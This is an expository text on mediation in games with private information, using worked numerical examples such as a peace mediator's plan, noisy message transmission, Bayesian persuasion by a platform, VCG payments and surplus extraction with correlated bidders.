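In the territorial dispute, honest countries could accept the arbitrator's rule. A mediator who can only recommend has to satisfy more conditions, because a country can lie, see the proposal and then go to war. Hörner and colleagues give formulas for the best plan such a mediator can offer. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) used those formulas to calculate a plan with specific numbers, which they then tested on people.

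Two contestants dispute a pie of size 1. Each is strong or weak with probability 1/2, independently of the other. War shrinks the pie to 0.7. Equally matched contestants then get 0.35 each, while a strong contestant takes the whole 0.7 from a weak one. The mediator follows this plan:

| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | With probability 5/8, recommends 0.7 for the strong and 0.3 for the weak; otherwise an equal split |
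| Both strong | With probability 1/2, recommends an equal split; otherwise refuses to mediate, and war follows |

For each combination of true type and report, an auditor works out which recommendations could follow and finds the player's best response to each. The table below gives the expected payoffs from the main strategies when the opponent is honest and obedient.

| True type | Report | Response to proposals | Against weak | Against strong | Average |
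|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Accept | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Weak | Strong | Accept | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Strong | Strong | Accept | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.525 |
| Strong | Weak | Accept | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| Strong | Weak | Fight | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.525 |

An honest weak contestant gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 5/8 × 0.3 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.375 against a strong one. If it claims to be strong, it gets 5/8 × 0.7 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.625 against a weak opponent. Against a strong opponent, it gets half the pie with probability 1/2 and otherwise gets nothing in a war, for an average of 0.25. Both reports therefore earn 0.4375 on average. The weak contestant doesn't gain by fighting after either report, because it would get at most 0.35 from war against a weak opponent and nothing against a strong one. The only proposal below 0.35 is 0.3, and the mediator recommends that share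 only when the opponent has reported being strong.

A strong contestant who tells the truth gets 0.625 against a weak opponent. Against another strong one it gets 0.5 or 0.35 with equal probability, an average of 0.425. Its overall average is 0.525. If it claims to be weak and accepts the mediator's proposal, it averages only 0.4375. But it can also claim to be weak and then fight. A proposal of 0.3 means the opponent is strong, so war brings 0.35. After a proposal of 0.5, the opponent is weak with probability 8/11, and war brings about 0.60 on average. Fighting is therefore better than accepting either proposal, and it brings 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/2 × 0.35 = 0.525 overall, the same as honesty. A designer who checked only lying followed by acceptance would conclude that honesty has an advantage of 0.0875, when its advantage is zero.

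The auditor must also check that an honest strong contestant accepts each proposal. A strong contestant offered 0.7 knows that its opponent is weak, and war would also bring it 0.7. If the mediator recommends an equal split, the opponent could be of either type. The chance of facing a weak opponent and receiving this proposal is 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16, and the chance of facing a strong opponent and receiving it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Given the proposal, the opponent is therefore weak with probability 3/7. War would bring 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, so the contestant does equally well by accepting half or fighting.

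The plan satisfies the honesty conditions. When both contestants follow it, war breaks out only if both are strong and the mediator refuses to mediate, which happens in one dispute out of eight.

### Where the numbers in the plan come from

The two fractions in the plan follow from two of the inequalities. Let *m* be the probability of an unequal proposal when one contestant is strong and the other weak, and let *h* be the probability that two strong contestants receive an equal proposal, so a larger *h* means fewer wars.

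- A weak contestant stays honest if 0.4*m* + 0.5*h* ≤ 0.5. A larger *m* or *h* makes it more attractive to claim strength.
- A strong contestant accepts an equal split if 0.2(1 − *m*) ≤ 0.15*h*. Fighting gains it 0.2 if the opponent turns out to be weak and loses it 0.15 if the opponent is strong.

The second condition requires 0.4*m* to be at least 0.4 − 0.3*h*. Putting this into the first condition gives 0.4 + 0.2*h* ≤ 0.5, so *h* can't exceed 1/2. If *h* is 1/2, *m* must be exactly 5/8. Hörner and colleagues prove that plans of other forms do no better.

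An arbitrator who could enforce awards would give a strong contestant 0.625 against a weak one. The mediator instead proposes 0.7 with probability 5/8 and 0.5 with probability 3/8. This gives the strong contestant the same average, and it has no reason to reject either proposal.

The best plan also depends on the prior. If only a third of contestants are strong, a weak one who claims strength is more likely to meet a weak opponent. Under the plan above, it would earn 0.5 by lying and about 0.458 by telling the truth. Casella and colleagues calculate the best plan for this case too. Two weak contestants still receive an equal split, but the mediator always refuses to mediate between two strong ones. When one is strong and the other weak, the mediator recommends 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 3/4 and otherwise refuses. A weak contestant then earns about 0.408 whether it lies or not. This plan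 keeps the peace in 7/9 of disputes, compared with 7/8 before. War is more common even though fewer contestants are strong, because the mediator has to threaten it more often to keep the weak ones honest.

Double deviations become more of a problem when strength is worth less in war. Suppose war leaves a pie of 0.8, from which a strong contestant gets 0.55 against a weak one and 0.4 against another strong one. The mediator might recommend 0.55 for the strong contestant and 0.45 for the weak one when they differ, and an equal split when both are weak. A strong contestant who poses as weak can then use the proposal to decide whether to fight. If offered 0.45, the impostor knows the opponent is strong and accepts, because war would bring only 0.4. If offered 0.5, the impostor knows the opponent is probably weak and fights for 0.55. To prevent this, the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' plan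 sometimes recommends an unequal split even to two weak contestants, so that a contestant who reported being weak can't tell as easily whether its opponent is strong.

### When the mediator can verify types

If the mediator can verify types, the designer can drop every inequality that involves a false report and keep only those that rule out disobedience after a truthful one. The original plan for the coin then works, because a mismatcher can no longer pose as a matcher, and playing safe yields 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 from guessing.

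In the peace plan, the condition that keeps weak contestants honest no longer applies, so the mediator can set *h* to 1, which means two strong contestants always receive an equal split. The only other requirement is that *m* be at least 1/4, so that strong contestants accept, and no dispute ends in war. With *m* at 1/4, weak contestants expect 0.475 instead of 0.4375, and strong ones still expect 0.525.

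Game theorists call an outcome that satisfies only the obedience conditions a Bayesian solution. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) measures how much a mediator's knowledge of the types can improve welfare in games where people choose among shared resources, such as transit routes, and each additional user of a resource adds less to total welfare. For one class of these games, a mediator who knows the types can always achieve the highest possible welfare in some equilibrium. If the mediator has to ask players for their types, the best equilibrium in at least one game in the class achieves only four fifths of that welfare.

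Having fewer conditions to satisfy also allows worse equilibria, which matters if the mediator is malicious or badly designed. Fujii proves that in a broader class of games with independent types, every communication equilibrium achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare. A mediator who knows the types can lower welfare further. One game in this class has a Bayesian solution that achieves at most 0.441 of the highest possible welfare.

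Dai and Merotto find a similar loss in their games with quadratic payoffs when the mediator has to ask players for their types. Whenever sharing information could raise the players' total payoff, the highest total a mediator can achieve while giving players no reason to lie is strictly below what it could achieve if it already knew their types.

Sometimes players can withhold evidence but not forge it, which is a case between the mediator relying on their reports and knowing their private information. For instance, a firm may be able to hide its accounts but not falsify them. The designer then only has to check that no player gains by withholding evidence. In the peace dispute, the mediator can treat anyone who stays silent as weak. A weak contestant then gains nothing by staying silent, and a strong one who stays silent and then fights gets 0.525, the same as it gets by showing its strength,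 so the plan without war still works.

This restriction also makes the calculation much smaller for games with many moves. Zhang and Sandholm show that when players can only reveal their information or stay silent, the linear program grows almost in proportion to the size of the game instead of roughly with the square of that size.

If players can tell some lies but not others, the designer must check which ones. Zhang and Sandholm's method relies on a nested range condition, under which a player who can pass for another type can also send every message available to that type. The condition fails if a small firm can pass for a medium-sized one and a medium-sized firm for a large one, but a small firm can't pass for a large one. In that case, a government that wants to subsidize medium-sized and large firms, but not small ones, could pay only firms that claim to be large. Medium-sized firms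 would make that claim, but small ones couldn't. If the government instead asked medium-sized firms to report truthfully and paid them too, small firms would claim to be medium-sized. No truthful direct mechanism can therefore achieve what this one does by relying on false reports.

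## Making honesty pay by limiting what players learn

When a mediator can't verify reports, players need another reason to tell the truth. The mediator can provide one even without money or enforcement power, because it decides how much each report reveals to other players. The usual method is garbling, which means adding noise to a report before passing it on so that the recipient can't fully infer what it said. The peace plan used a related method to hide each contestant's report from the other. Garbling is easiest to study in games with one informed player, the sender, and one player who acts, the receiver.

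### A report the receiver can't be sure of

*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely states. Only the sender knows the state, so the state is the sender's type. The receiver chooses one of five actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| Receiver's action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁: go all in on state 1 | 0, 10 | 1, 0 |
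| *a*₂: go all in on state 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 |
| *a*₃: lean towards state 1 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 |
| *a*₄: lean towards state 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 9 |
| *a*₅: play safe | 2, 7 | 2, 7 |

A receiver who learns nothing plays safe and gets 7, because leaning either way would average 6.5 and going all in would average 5. The sender gets 2.

Suppose the mediator passes reports on unchanged and the receiver believes them. The receiver then takes the most extreme action in favor of the reported state. The sender gets 0 by being honest and 1 by lying, so the sender lies. The sender would much prefer a moderate action that favors the true state, but a receiver who is certain of the state has no reason to choose one.

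If the mediator passes the report on with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks one of the two messages at random, an honest sender's message is correct with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A receiver who gets the message "state 1" and believes the sender is honest expects 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 4 = 7.33 from leaning towards state 1, 7 from playing safe and 6.67 from going all in, so the receiver leans towards state 1. In state 1, an honest sender expects 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 3 = 4.33, while a lying one expects 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 3 = 3.67. State 2 works the same way. Honesty is therefore strictly best for the sender, and both players do better than they would without communication.

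The mediator could pass on more of the reports. The receiver is willing to lean as long as the message is correct with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, so the mediator can pass on between a fifth and three fifths of the reports. At three fifths, the sender expects a payoff of 4.6 and the receiver expects 8. If the mediator passes on more than that, the receiver goes all in and the sender starts lying again.

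The sender can't garble the message alone. If the receiver leans whichever way the message points, a sender in state 1 gets 5 from the message "state 1" and 3 from "state 2", and so never wants to send "state 2". The receiver would work this out and go all in. Direct talk does have an informative equilibrium in this game, in which the sender lies one time in five, and the receiver goes all in two times out of three and otherwise leans. The receiver gets 8, but the sender gets only 1.67, less than from saying nothing. As Blume and colleagues point out, using a mediator is a form of commitment, because the mediator keeps adding noise in cases where the sender would prefer to stop.

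### Pigeons, dice and repeated games

The idea came out of research on repeated games. In the early 1980s, Françoise Forges was studying games in which two players meet repeatedly, one player has private information, and that player's actions matter only as signals. *Correlated equilibria in a class of repeated games with incomplete information* (Forges 1985) includes a game in which direct talk achieves nothing but a suitable mediator helps both players. In her later survey, *Games with incomplete information*, Forges (2019) explains that no conversation, however long, can produce the mediator's outcome in that game.

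Myerson made the same point with a messenger pigeon. The sender knows whether the state is A or B, which are equally likely, and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) reproduces the payoffs from a handbook chapter, *Communication, correlated equilibria and incentive compatibility* (Myerson, 1994):

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
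| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

Without information, the receiver chooses Y. The sender wants to reveal state A and conceal state B. If messages always arrive, the receiver takes silence about A as proof of B and chooses Z. The sender then prefers to claim A in both states, so the receiver ignores the claim.

Suppose instead that the sender can communicate only by releasing a pigeon, which gets lost half the time. The sender releases it in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, it may have got lost, so the state is still A with probability 1/3, and the receiver is willing to choose Y. In state A, the sender gets 1 on average by releasing the pigeon and 0 by keeping it. In state B, the sender gets 1.5 on average by releasing it and 2 by keeping it. The sender's expected payoff over both states rises from 1 to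 1.5, and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

This arrangement would fail with a more reliable pigeon. If the pigeon got lost only a third of the time, a receiver who saw no pigeon would assign state A a probability of only 1/4. The receiver would then choose Z, so a sender in state B would release the pigeon. The arrangement would still work with a less reliable pigeon, but the receiver would learn about state A less often.

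Survey researchers had used noise for a similar purpose since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed a way to ask about drug use or tax evasion. Respondents privately roll a die. On a roll of 1 to 4, they answer whether they have the sensitive trait, and on a 5 or 6 they answer whether they lack it. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence about any one person. But if everyone is truthful, a researcher who gets 40 percent "yes" answers can work out that about 20 percent have the trait. A respondent who cares only about looking innocent still does better by giving the less incriminating answer, whether or not it is true. Blume and colleagues note that Lars Ljungqvist's 1993 analysis of the method therefore assumed that people also get some satisfaction from telling the truth. Noise makes honesty less harmful to the person reporting, but that person still needs a reason to be honest. In the pigeon example,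 the reason is the sender's wish to reveal state A.

### Talking, reporting and committing

Many senders want the same thing whatever they know. A seller, for instance, wants more sales whether or not the product is good. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) studies such senders, and one of its examples is a seller on an online platform. The numbers below illustrate one case of that example.

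A laptop suits either designers or gamers, and only the seller knows which. Buyers initially think it suits gamers with probability 0.2. The buyers are two designers and one gamer, who each value a suitable laptop at 1 and an unsuitable one at 0. The price is 1/3, so they buy if they think the laptop suits them with probability at least 1/3. With no further information, the two designers buy and the gamer doesn't. All three would buy if they thought the probability that it suits gamers was between 1/3 and 2/3.

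If the seller talks to the buyers directly, every message the seller is willing to send must bring the same expected sales, since otherwise the seller would choose the one that sells most. The best the seller can do is sell two laptops.

The platform can do better by committing to the following rule:

| Seller's report | Platform's message to all buyers |
|---|---|
| Suits designers | "For designers" with probability 2/3, "unclear" with probability 1/3 |
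| Suits gamers | "For gamers" with probability 1/3, "unclear" with probability 2/3 |

When the platform announces "unclear", buyers think the laptop suits gamers with probability 1/3, and all three buy. "For designers" brings two sales and "for gamers" brings one. The seller therefore expects 2.33 sales from either report and has no reason to lie. The platform keeps the seller honest by sometimes announcing that a laptop is for gamers, even though the seller then makes one sale instead of three.

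This loss would be unnecessary if the platform could test the laptop itself, or if the seller could commit to a disclosure rule before learning what the laptop is like. Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion. Under the best rule, the announcement is always "unclear" for a gaming laptop and is "unclear" half the time for a designer laptop, which raises expected sales to 2.6. The rule fails if it relies on the seller's report, because reporting "gamers" would bring three sales for certain, while reporting "designers" would bring only 2.5 on average.

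Buyers do best when the platform has to ask the seller for information. Their combined surplus is then 1.02, compared with 0.93 when they talk to the seller directly or when the seller commits in advance. The announcements that keep the seller honest also give buyers more information. Forges describes another example, from Andrés Salamanca, that shows the same pattern. The sender gets 2 from direct talk, 2.5 through a mediator and 2.8 by committing. The receiver gets 4.1 with the mediator and 3.8 when the sender commits.

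### When mediation helps and when asking has a cost

Corrao and Dai write *p* for the prior, μ for the receiver's belief after a message and *v* for the sender's expected payoff at that belief. A mediator's plan keeps the sender honest exactly when

Cov[*v*, μ(ω)] = 0 for every state ω.

Messages that make a state seem more likely must not be better or worse for the sender on average. Reporting a state makes those messages more frequent, so if they were better for the sender, the sender would report that state whether or not it was true. In the platform's plan, the beliefs that the laptop suits gamers are 0, 1/3 and 1, with sales of 2, 3 and 1 respectively. Sales rise and then fall as the belief increases, and the platform chooses the probabilities so that the two effects cancel out. Direct talk must meet the stricter condition that *v* doesn't vary at all, while a sender who commits in advance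 faces neither condition.

Let *V*<sub>CT</sub>, *V*<sub>MD</sub> and *V*<sub>BP</sub> be the most the sender can expect from direct talk ("cheap talk"), mediation and Bayesian persuasion. Having to ask the sender, instead of checking the facts, has a cost under this condition:

*V*<sub>BP</sub>(*p*) > *V*<sub>MD</sub>(*p*) if and only if *V*<sub>BP</sub>(*p*) > *V*<sub>CT</sub>(*p*).

A mediator never fully closes the gap between direct talk and commitment. If the sender's payoff varies from message to message under an honest plan, a committed sender could raise the average payoff by making the higher-payoff messages slightly more frequent and the others slightly less. This change is feasible because payoffs and beliefs are uncorrelated, so the average belief still equals the prior. The mediator's plan can therefore match commitment only if the payoff never varies, and in that case direct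 talk can achieve the same payoff without a mediator.

For mediation to beat talk, the sender needs a belief that is attractive and, further from the prior in the same direction, one that is unattractive. Formally, there must be a belief μ⁺ with value *v*⁺ and a belief μ⁻ with value *v*⁻, both attainable by direct talk starting from those beliefs, such that

μ⁺ lies between *p* and μ⁻, and *v*⁺ > *V*<sub>CT</sub>(*p*) > *v*⁻.

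Corrao and Dai call this condition directional improvability. It is necessary for mediation to help, and when the receiver has finitely many actions, it is also sufficient for almost every prior. In the laptop example, μ⁺ is 1/3, with three sales, and μ⁻ is 1, with one. The order matters because a belief farther from the prior has more influence on the covariance, so the mediator can balance frequent good news with rare bad news.

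If buyers instead initially think the laptop suits gamers with probability 0.8, only the gamer buys. The seller would gain if buyers became less sure, but no belief leads to fewer than one sale, so the platform cannot offset a message that raises sales with one that lowers them. Mediation therefore doesn't help the seller, although a platform that could test the laptop would still raise sales.

All this assumes that the sender ranks the receiver's actions in the same order in every state. In the five-action example, the sender wants the receiver to lean towards whichever state is true, which itself gives the sender a reason to be honest. A sender who could commit in advance could expect at most 4.6 there, and a mediator who passes on three fifths of the reports achieves the same payoff. With a mediator, having to ask the sender for the state therefore doesn't lower the sender's best expected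 payoff, whereas direct talk gives the sender at most 2.

When several players have private information, the mediator can also reward honesty with better advice. Dai and Merotto study competing firms that each know only their own demand. Under conditions they specify, public announcements convey nothing, but a mediator can get firms to be honest by giving more informative recommendations to those that report low demand.

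### How much the conflict of interest matters

In a standard model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, an expert knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A receiver chooses an action and wants it to equal that number, while the expert wants it to be higher by a fixed bias *b*. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. The expert can convey nothing by talking directly to the receiver once *b* reaches 1/4, but can convey some information through a mediator until *b* reaches 1/2.

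*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) compares mediation with direct talk, using a formula from earlier work by Goltsman and colleagues. With the best mediator, the receiver's expected loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for biases up to 1/2. At *b* = 1/4 this is 0.0625, compared with 0.0833 from direct talk. At *b* = 1/8, a single direct message does as well as the best mediator, with a loss of about 0.036. The two also tie at 1/18, 1/32 and every other bias of the form 1/(2*j*²), where *j* is a whole number. At biases between these points, the mediator does better.

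The mediator doesn't need to understand the reports to achieve this. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) prove that a faulty channel is enough if it sometimes replaces the expert's message with a random one and has the right error rate. For almost every bias at which direct talk conveys something, even a small error rate helps. According to Forges, when the conflict is mild (*b* is at most 1/8), players can also match the best mediator by talking back and forth for a few rounds. To create the necessary uncertainty, each player names a random number, and the combination decides how the conversation continues, so neither controls the result.

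### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Players may not want to trust anyone with their private information. Whether they can do without a mediator depends mainly on how many players there are.

Two players often can't replace a mediator by talking to each other. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, explain that both players know every message in their conversation, so they can't reproduce a mediator's private recommendations. More rounds of talk wouldn't help the laptop seller either, because a sender who wants the same thing in every state gains nothing from them. But Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, prove that when the receiver has only two actions, a mediator can't give either player more than a long enough conversation could. With three actions, a mediator can sometimes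 give both players more.

Two players can also get around the problem if they receive coded instructions before they talk. Forges proved in 1985 that a sender and a receiver can then achieve, with a single message, everything that a mediator could. The following example adapts a scheme of Salamanca's to the laptop market. The seller can send one of two signals, left or right. Before the seller speaks, a device that knows nothing about the laptop picks one of these rows at random, with equal probability. It shows the row's first entry only to the seller and the second only to the buyers.

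| Instruction to the seller | Meaning of "right" for the buyers |
|---|---|
| Send "left" for designers, "right" for gamers | For gamers |
| Send "left" for designers, "right" for gamers | Unclear |
| Always send "right" | Unclear |

"Left" always means the laptop is for designers. A seller with the first instruction can't tell whether "right" will bring one sale or three, and "left" brings two, so the seller has no reason to disobey. A seller with the other instruction knows that "right" will bring three sales. The buyers end up with the same information as under the platform's rule, but the device is never told what the laptop is like. Vida and Forges extend the result to two players who both have private information and both act, although their conversation may have no fixed limit. The device secretly selects the round in which the players exchange the real information, and they discover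 which round it was only after they have exchanged their messages, so neither can learn the other's secret and then quit.

Larger groups can hide information by splitting it up. Gerardi illustrates this with three players who want to pick one of three plans at random and tell player 3 only player 3's part. Player 2 secretly picks a plan and player 1 secretly picks a way of shuffling the plans, and together these determine the final plan. Player 1 also invents a code and gives player 2 a table that combines the shuffle with the code, so player 2 can send player 3 the final plan in coded form without being able to read it. Player 1 then gives player 3 a key that translates each coded plan only into player 3's own action, so nobody knows the whole plan. Player 2 could still sabotage the plan with a false message, so in Gerardi's full scheme three players send each message and the recipient follows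 the majority.

| Players | Can conversation replace any mediator? |
|---|---|
| Two | Not in general, unless they receive correlated signals first |
| Three | Yes, if the others can punish a player who cheats, but no fixed number of rounds is always enough |
| Four | Yes, in Nash equilibrium |
| Five or more | Yes, even if punishments must be ones that players would want to carry out |

Gerardi's result for five players and the result for four both need some technical conditions. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018) established the limit for three players in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*. In a conversation with a known last round, the threat of punishment must stop being effective at some point, which invalidates an earlier scheme by Elchanan Ben-Porath.

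Abraham and colleagues also ask how many players are needed to replace a mediator with conversation when up to *k* of them collude for gain and up to *t* others behave maliciously or unpredictably. Conversation can replace any mediator with more than 3*k* + 3*t* players, or more than 2*k* + 3*t* if a suitable punishment exists. Guarding against one self-interested player and one malicious player therefore takes seven players, or six with a punishment. With fewer players, some mediators cannot be replaced.

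Cryptography allows smaller groups if players have limited computing power and will tolerate a small remaining incentive to cheat. With an established system for verifying each other's digital keys, the group needs only more than *k* + *t* members, so even two self-interested players can come close to what a mediator offers. They must trust the key system instead of a mediator, which Abraham and colleagues think may be easier for groups that form and dissolve quickly on the internet.

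## Making honesty pay with payments or large numbers

With the right payments, a mediator can make honesty each player's best choice whatever the others do, without relying on noise or confidentiality. It does this by charging players for the effect of their own reports. If payments are ruled out but the group is large, the mediator can give advice that hardly depends on any single report, which leaves players little to gain by lying.

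### Paying the second-highest bid

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth 80 to one bidder. The table shows that bidder's profit from three possible bids.

| Own bid | Highest rival bid is 50 | Highest rival bid is 70 | Highest rival bid is 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 (the truth) | 30 | 10 | 0 |
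| 100 | 30 | 10 | −10 |

The bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays. A bidder who values the item at 80 and bids 80 wins whenever the price is below 80, which is exactly when the bidder wants to buy. By bidding lower, the bidder can only miss a profitable purchase, and by bidding higher, can only add a purchase at a loss. Unlike in a first-price auction, bidders don't need to know the prior or guess what their rivals will do.

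The seller can also set a minimum price without giving anyone a reason to lie, because it works like one more rival bid. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) gives an example in which bidders' values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and the object is worth nothing to the seller. The most profitable minimum is 50 for any number of bidders. With two bidders, it raises the seller's expected revenue from 33.3 to 41.7, but the object goes unsold a quarter of the time.

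### Charging players for the harm they cause

William Vickrey analyzed the second-price auction in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended its principle to other decisions in the early 1970s. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, all players report what each option is worth to them in money. The mediator chooses the option *x*\* with the highest total and charges each player the loss that the player's presence causes the others:

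payment of player *i* = max over *x* of Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*)

Both sums include the reported values *v*ⱼ of all players except *i*. Suppose three neighbors have to agree whether a bus should stop at the north or the south end of their street.

| Neighbor | Value of north | Value of south | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 |

North wins by 70 to 50. Without A, the stop would be in the south, which is worth 50 to B and C together, so A pays 50. B and C pay nothing because the stop would be in the north with or without either of them. If north were worth only 40 to A, A could still get it by claiming 70, but would then pay 50 for something worth 40.

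The same reasoning applies to any decision. A player's payoff is their own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The player can't change that amount, so they want the mediator to choose the option that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. The mediator does that if the player is honest. The argument works even if the others lie, so honesty is a dominant strategy as long as each player's value doesn't depend on the others' types. In an auction of one object, the second-highest bidder would get the object if the winner were absent, so the winner pays that bidder's bid, as in a second-price auction.

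The mediator can't share A's 50 between B and C, because B could then claim that south is worth 59, which would raise A's payment to 69 and B's share from 25 to 34.50. The rule protects only against players who lie on their own. If B and C both claim that south is worth 100 to them, south wins and neither pays anything, since south would still have won without either one of them.

### Cross-checking correlated reports

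These payments usually leave players with a profit, called an information rent, because a seller who doesn't know their values can't charge them the full amount. But types are often correlated. For example, two firms that have surveyed neighboring oil fields tend to reach similar estimates, so one firm's report is evidence about the other's estimate. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) characterizes the cases in which a seller can use such evidence to earn as much on average as if she knew every bidder's value.

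*Optimal Auction Design* gives an example in which two bidders each value an object at 10 or 100 with equal probability, and each has a two-thirds chance of facing a rival with the same value. The higher of the two values averages 70, but a second-price auction brings in only 40 on average. The seller would like to charge the winner the full reported value, but a bidder with a value of 100 would then claim 10, hoping that the rival also reports 10 and that the seller's coin toss breaks the tie in the liar's favor. This lie would bring an average profit of 1/3 × 1/2 × 90 = 15.

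To prevent this lie, the seller requires anyone who reports 10 to accept a side bet. The bidder pays 30 if the rival reports 100 and receives 15 if the rival reports 10. An honest bidder breaks even on average, since 2/3 × 15 − 1/3 × 30 = 0. A bidder who reports 10 but has a value of 100 is more likely to face a rival with a value of 100, and so loses 2/3 × 30 − 1/3 × 15 = 15 on average, which cancels the gain from lying. The seller collects the full 70.

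*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which honesty is a dominant strategy. The seller holds a second-price auction and adds a charge that depends only on the other bidders' reports. With the numbers above, each bidder pays 60 if the rival reports 100 and receives 30 if the rival reports 10. Bidders can't influence their own charge, so it doesn't affect their incentives. The charge averages 0 for a bidder with a value of 10 and 30 for a bidder with a value of 100, which is what each expects to earn in the auction.

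For this version to work in general, a bidder's possible values must lead to sufficiently different predictions about the rivals. Formally, each value the bidder might have gives a probability distribution over the others' values, and these distributions must be linearly independent. If the bidders' values are independent, these distributions are all the same, so a bet that is fair to a bidder who reports honestly is also fair to one who lies.

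### What the side bets require of the players

Even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough for the seller to take all or nearly all the information rents, according to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019). But a weaker correlation requires larger bets. Suppose each bidder has a 51 percent chance of facing a rival with the same value, instead of two thirds. In the version with a dominant strategy, each bidder would then pay about 1,125 when the rival reports 100 and receive about 1,080 when the rival reports 10, for an object worth at most 100.

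Bidders accept such bets only if they care solely about their average winnings and can afford to lose. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits Robert with showing that the seller cannot take everything if bidders dislike risk or have limited liability. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, add budget limits, collusion and competition as obstacles. In Myerson's example, ruling out payments from the seller to the bidders lowers the highest possible revenue from 70 to 66.67.

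The seller must also know the prior. Suppose she believes that the two bidders have the same value two thirds of the time, but the true figure is 60 percent and the bidders know it. In Myerson's version, a bidder with a value of 100 who claims 10 would now, on average, gain 18 from the auction and lose 12 on the side bet, so lying is profitable. In the dominant-strategy version, bidders who take part are still honest, but those with a value of 10 now lose 6 on average and would rather stay away.

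A seller with less precise knowledge can sometimes still take the whole surplus. Lopomo and colleagues prove that she can do so despite a little uncertainty about what bidders believe, but not if the uncertainty is large enough. Fu and colleagues study a seller who knows only that the prior is one of several candidates and who can observe some values drawn from the true one. If the candidates are linearly independent, one sample is enough. The seller makes each bidder's side bet depend on the sample, rather than using it to guess the true prior. Brooks and Du (2021) nevertheless doubt that these mechanisms are practical, because designers may not know how information is correlated and bidders may find the rules too complicated.

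A designer can also use correlation more cautiously. *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) proposes an auction for advertising slots in AI assistants' answers. The auction uses rivals' bids to estimate how much a bidder is probably willing to pay, and charges the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Nobody pays more than their bid, and honesty is a dominant strategy for every prior in the family the auction allows, so a bad estimate lowers the seller's revenue but gives bidders no reason to lie. The seller doesn't capture all the value. In tests with language models bidding on behalf of advertisers, revenue was 6.2 percent higher than in a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price.

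### Why efficient trade can need a subsidy

Payments can also fail because someone has to fund them. In the earlier example of a sale from Myerson's Nobel lecture, all four combinations of values are equally likely. A mediator can make honesty a dominant strategy by charging the buyer the lowest value the buyer could report, and paying the seller the highest value the seller could report, with the sale still going ahead.

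| Seller's value | Buyer's value | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Mediator's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | +20 |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | −60 |
| 80 | 100 | 100 | 80 | +20 |
| 80 | 20 | No sale | No sale | 0 |

Every worthwhile sale takes place, but the mediator loses 5 per meeting on average. No other payments can reduce this loss, even if honesty only has to be best on average. A buyer who values the object at 20 gets it half the time, so he will pay at most 10 on average. A buyer who values it at 100 could pose as that buyer and earn 50 − 10 = 40, so he will pay at most 100 − 40 = 60. Buyers therefore pay at most 35 on average. A seller who values the object at 80 sells half the time, so he needs at least 40 on average. A seller who values it at 0 could claim 80 and collect the same amount, so he must also receive at least 40, which is 5 more than buyers pay on average.

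Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that this problem is general when values vary continuously. Suppose the two traders' values are independent and each can fall anywhere in its own range, with the two ranges overlapping. Then no mechanism, whether or not it leads traders to report honestly, has an equilibrium in which every worthwhile sale takes place, no trader expects a loss and no outsider provides a subsidy. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient subsidy is 1/6 per meeting, which equals the average gain from efficient trade.

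Without a subsidy, the best rule in this case allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It achieves 84 percent of the possible gains. The traders can reach the same outcome without a mediator by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for more than their value and the buyer offers less than theirs. For instance, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48.

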